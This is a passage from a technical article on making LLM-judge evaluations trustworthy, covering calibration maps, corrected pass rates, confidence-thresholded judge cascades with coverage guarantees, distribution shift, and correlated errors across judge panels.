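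Judging all five systems this way cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score every answer. The published prices imply that the $4.05 included only about 250 labels, with all five systems sharing one map. Most of the saving comes from using a cheap judge with few labels. Sharing the map is the riskiest part of the method and saves little more, since labelling 5% of each system's answers separately would raise the total only to about $6.25.

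### Testing the map on each new system

A judge's errors can differ between systems, so a map fitted on one system's answers can fail on another's, even if both answer the same prompts.

Landesberg and Narayan therefore test the map on every new system. They collect trusted labels for a small sample of its answers, subtract the map's prediction from each label and check whether the average difference is zero. Three of the four new systems passed. The misleading system failed because the map overestimated its quality by 31 points out of 100. They decline to report a score for a system that fails unless they refit the map with trusted labels for that system's answers. In a separate test on programming problems, the check also showed that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points.

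Causal Judge Evaluation suggests 50 to 200 labels per system. That is enough to catch a 31-point error, but not the smaller errors that matter most when comparing a router with a strong model. If experts pass about 90% of replies and the judge's scores explain little of the variation, the margin of error is about 4 points with 200 labels and about 8 with 50. In the last section, a judge bias of only 2.4 points hid most of the router's loss, and a bias that small would usually pass the test. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A map that is 5 points too high on billing requests and 5 points too low on contract requests passes if the two are equally common.

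### Correcting pass or fail verdicts

If the judge gives only a pass or a fail, there is no scale to map. The method of Lee and colleagues instead reverses the pass-rate formula from the Gemma 4 study:

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the last section, the judge passed 75.6% of the routed system's replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The correction gives 0.456 / 0.60, or 76%, which is the true rate. If the company instead reuses the specificity of 0.80 that it measured on the strong model's replies, it gets 0.556 / 0.70, or 79.4%. The strong model's true rate is 80%, so the corrected estimate shows a loss of 0.6 points when the true loss is four.

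Fiedler found that reusing error rates like this can be worse than not correcting at all. In the biology test described earlier, where the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, correcting with shared error rates made the better model look clearly worse. This happens because, when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

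Landesberg and Narayan compared the two corrections on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers. Mapping the judge's full scores gave a margin of error of 1.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the pass-or-fail formula. But the formula was more accurate when the labelled sample was unrepresentative. When answer A won 30% of the labelled pairs but about 51% of the test pairs, the map's estimate was 14 points too low, while the formula's average error stayed below 1 point. A company that deliberately labels extra failures, as the auditors of the SQL judge did, has to weight them back to their normal share before fitting a map.

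### A guarantee for single verdicts

An accurate average doesn't tell a company which verdicts to believe. In *Trust or Escalate*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, a judge compares two answers and also estimates its confidence that people would agree with its choice. If its confidence is below a threshold λ, the case goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The guarantee is

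P(judge agrees with the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

The company chooses α, the share of disagreement it will tolerate among accepted verdicts. The second probability, 1 − δ, allows for the chance that the labelled sample is unrepresentative. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, at least nine in ten labelled samples would produce a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 85% of the time.

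The method starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts the disagreements among the labelled cases above the threshold and uses that count to calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. For example, if 200 labelled cases are above the current threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them, the observed rate is 10% and the upper limit is 13.3%. That limit is under 15%, so the threshold passes. A lower threshold includes 300 cases with 39 disagreements. The observed rate of 13% is still under 15%, but the upper limit is 15.8%, so the search stops and keeps the previous threshold.

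This caution is necessary. When Jung and colleagues used the observed rate alone, with GPT-4 as the judge, they met the target in only 48% to 57% of runs.

The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves many cases without a verdict. Judges' own probabilities were badly overconfident, so Trust or Escalate showed the judge examples of individual annotators' choices, asked it to predict each annotator's verdict, and averaged the results over five simulated annotators. For GPT-4, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 points to 10 on one dataset.

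With several judges, the method first sets a threshold for the cheapest one. It then sets the next judge's threshold using only the labelled cases that the first judge escalated. It divides δ among the judges so that the guarantee covers the whole cascade.

### Coverage and cost

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of three models that are now old (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo) on three datasets. They set the thresholds using 500 human-labelled cases for two of the datasets and 392 for the third, and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits.

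| Dataset | Target agreement | Cases given a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

On Arena, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 by itself judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time and never met the 85% target.

The savings depend on what the cascade replaces. With five simulated annotators, the Arena cascade costs 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one annotator, it costs 34% less than asking GPT-4 and still gives a verdict on 60.9% of cases. When the target is lowered to 80%, the cascade covers 77.6% of cases for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost, and a version without GPT-4 covers 68.3% for about an eighth.

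The cases without a verdict are harder. People agreed on 81.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of the others, so a win rate calculated only from accepted verdicts describes the easier cases. If the company needed a verdict on every one of 10,000 comparisons at the 85% target, experts would have to settle about 3,700, almost ten times the 385 labels needed to estimate a pass rate. The method makes sense when individual verdicts matter, but it is a poor way to measure an average.

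Individual verdicts do matter in a cascade that answers customers. The company could use the same search to decide when to accept Haiku's draft, with α as the largest share of bad replies it will tolerate among those it accepts. It would escalate uncertain drafts to Opus, but the guarantee wouldn't cover Opus's replies unless the company checked them too.

### When the requests or models change

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are independent random draws from the same population as the cases the judge will grade later. Suppose that, above its threshold, the judge agrees with experts on 95% of billing replies and 70% of contract replies. If 80% of accepted verdicts concern billing, overall agreement is 90%, above a target of 85%. If a new router changes the mix to half billing and half contracts, agreement falls to 82.5%, although the judge and its threshold haven't changed.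 A new cheap model can have the same effect if the judge is worse at spotting that model's mistakes.

A change of models doesn't always break the guarantee in practice. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on Arena answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another. The cascade still met each target in more than 90% of runs, though at the 85% target it gave a verdict on only 55.4% of cases. All the requests still came from Arena, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when users' requests change. A confidence score learned from data may improve the cascade. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) retested the cascade on four datasets and met the target most often with such a score.

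*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger changes. Its small models pick from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message, and decline to answer when confidence is low. The researchers used a similar search to set thresholds, aiming for at most 10% errors among answered requests. They then changed the topics, the frequency of each correct answer or the wording of the options. With a learned measure of risk, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model, which is close to the 3 or so that the method would allow even without a change. With the model's highest probability as the measure, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 tests. The researchers note that no guarantee is possible for changes the labelled data doesn't represent.

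To detect changes, they also compared how often the model picked each option with how often it used to. This caught 95% to 99% of shifts in the frequency of correct answers, which monitoring the model's confidence missed. The comparison needs no labels, but finding out whether quality has fallen requires new labels or the randomised audits described in the last section.

### Cheap decision models in front of LLM judges

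Judge cascades have become much cheaper to build since 2024. Decision models are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 human-labelled gradings. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

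The researchers then simulated cascades in which a decision model grades everything and passes its uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. A cascade that started with Jev could match the best LLM judge for less than half the judge's cost on seven of nine sets of gradings. But no cascade with these judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold using the test answers.

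A cascade can beat its stronger judge only on cases where the cheaper judge decides correctly without escalating and the stronger judge would have been wrong, and there were few such cases. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The rate was almost the same for more expensive models from the same companies. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the human raters disagreed with each other on most of the cases involved.

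Escalating to a better judge therefore mostly saves money compared with using that judge for everything. It does little to correct mistakes that both judges make.

### Why more judges don't replace trusted labels

Asking many judges at once has the same problem. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and by the same formula an unlimited number of judges with equally correlated errors would be equivalent to only 2.6. The first five provided 90% of what all nine did.

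Choosing models from different companies didn't solve this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised that to only 72.2%, even with the correct answers used to set the weights.

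*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping products, and found they were worth 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel worth few independent votes can be useful.

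Trusted labels can show which judges are worth paying for. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, build a panel one judge at a time. For each candidate, they use labelled cases to measure how much its verdicts would improve predictions of the trusted label, given the judges already chosen:

gain = prediction error of the current panel − prediction error with the new judge added

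They add judges one at a time, choosing the one with the largest gain after a penalty for its cost, and stop when no gain exceeds a set minimum. If a judge helps with only one kind of request, they add it to the panel only for those requests.

On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to fool judges, this procedure used an average of 3.5 of the seven available judges. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for a simple panel of all seven. On Arena preferences, the procedure stopped after one judge because the others added nothing. With four exact copies of one judge added to the pool, the procedure ignored the copies, while a panel that weighted judges by estimated reliability became less accurate because it counted the same opinion five times.

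On two benchmarks, RewardBench and MATH-500, combining every judge's verdict gave more accurate predictions than stopping early, but cost about three to four times as much. The choice of specialists on LLMBar was also unstable. Even the most common assignments of a judge to a kind of request appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data, so a company would need more labels before relying on them.
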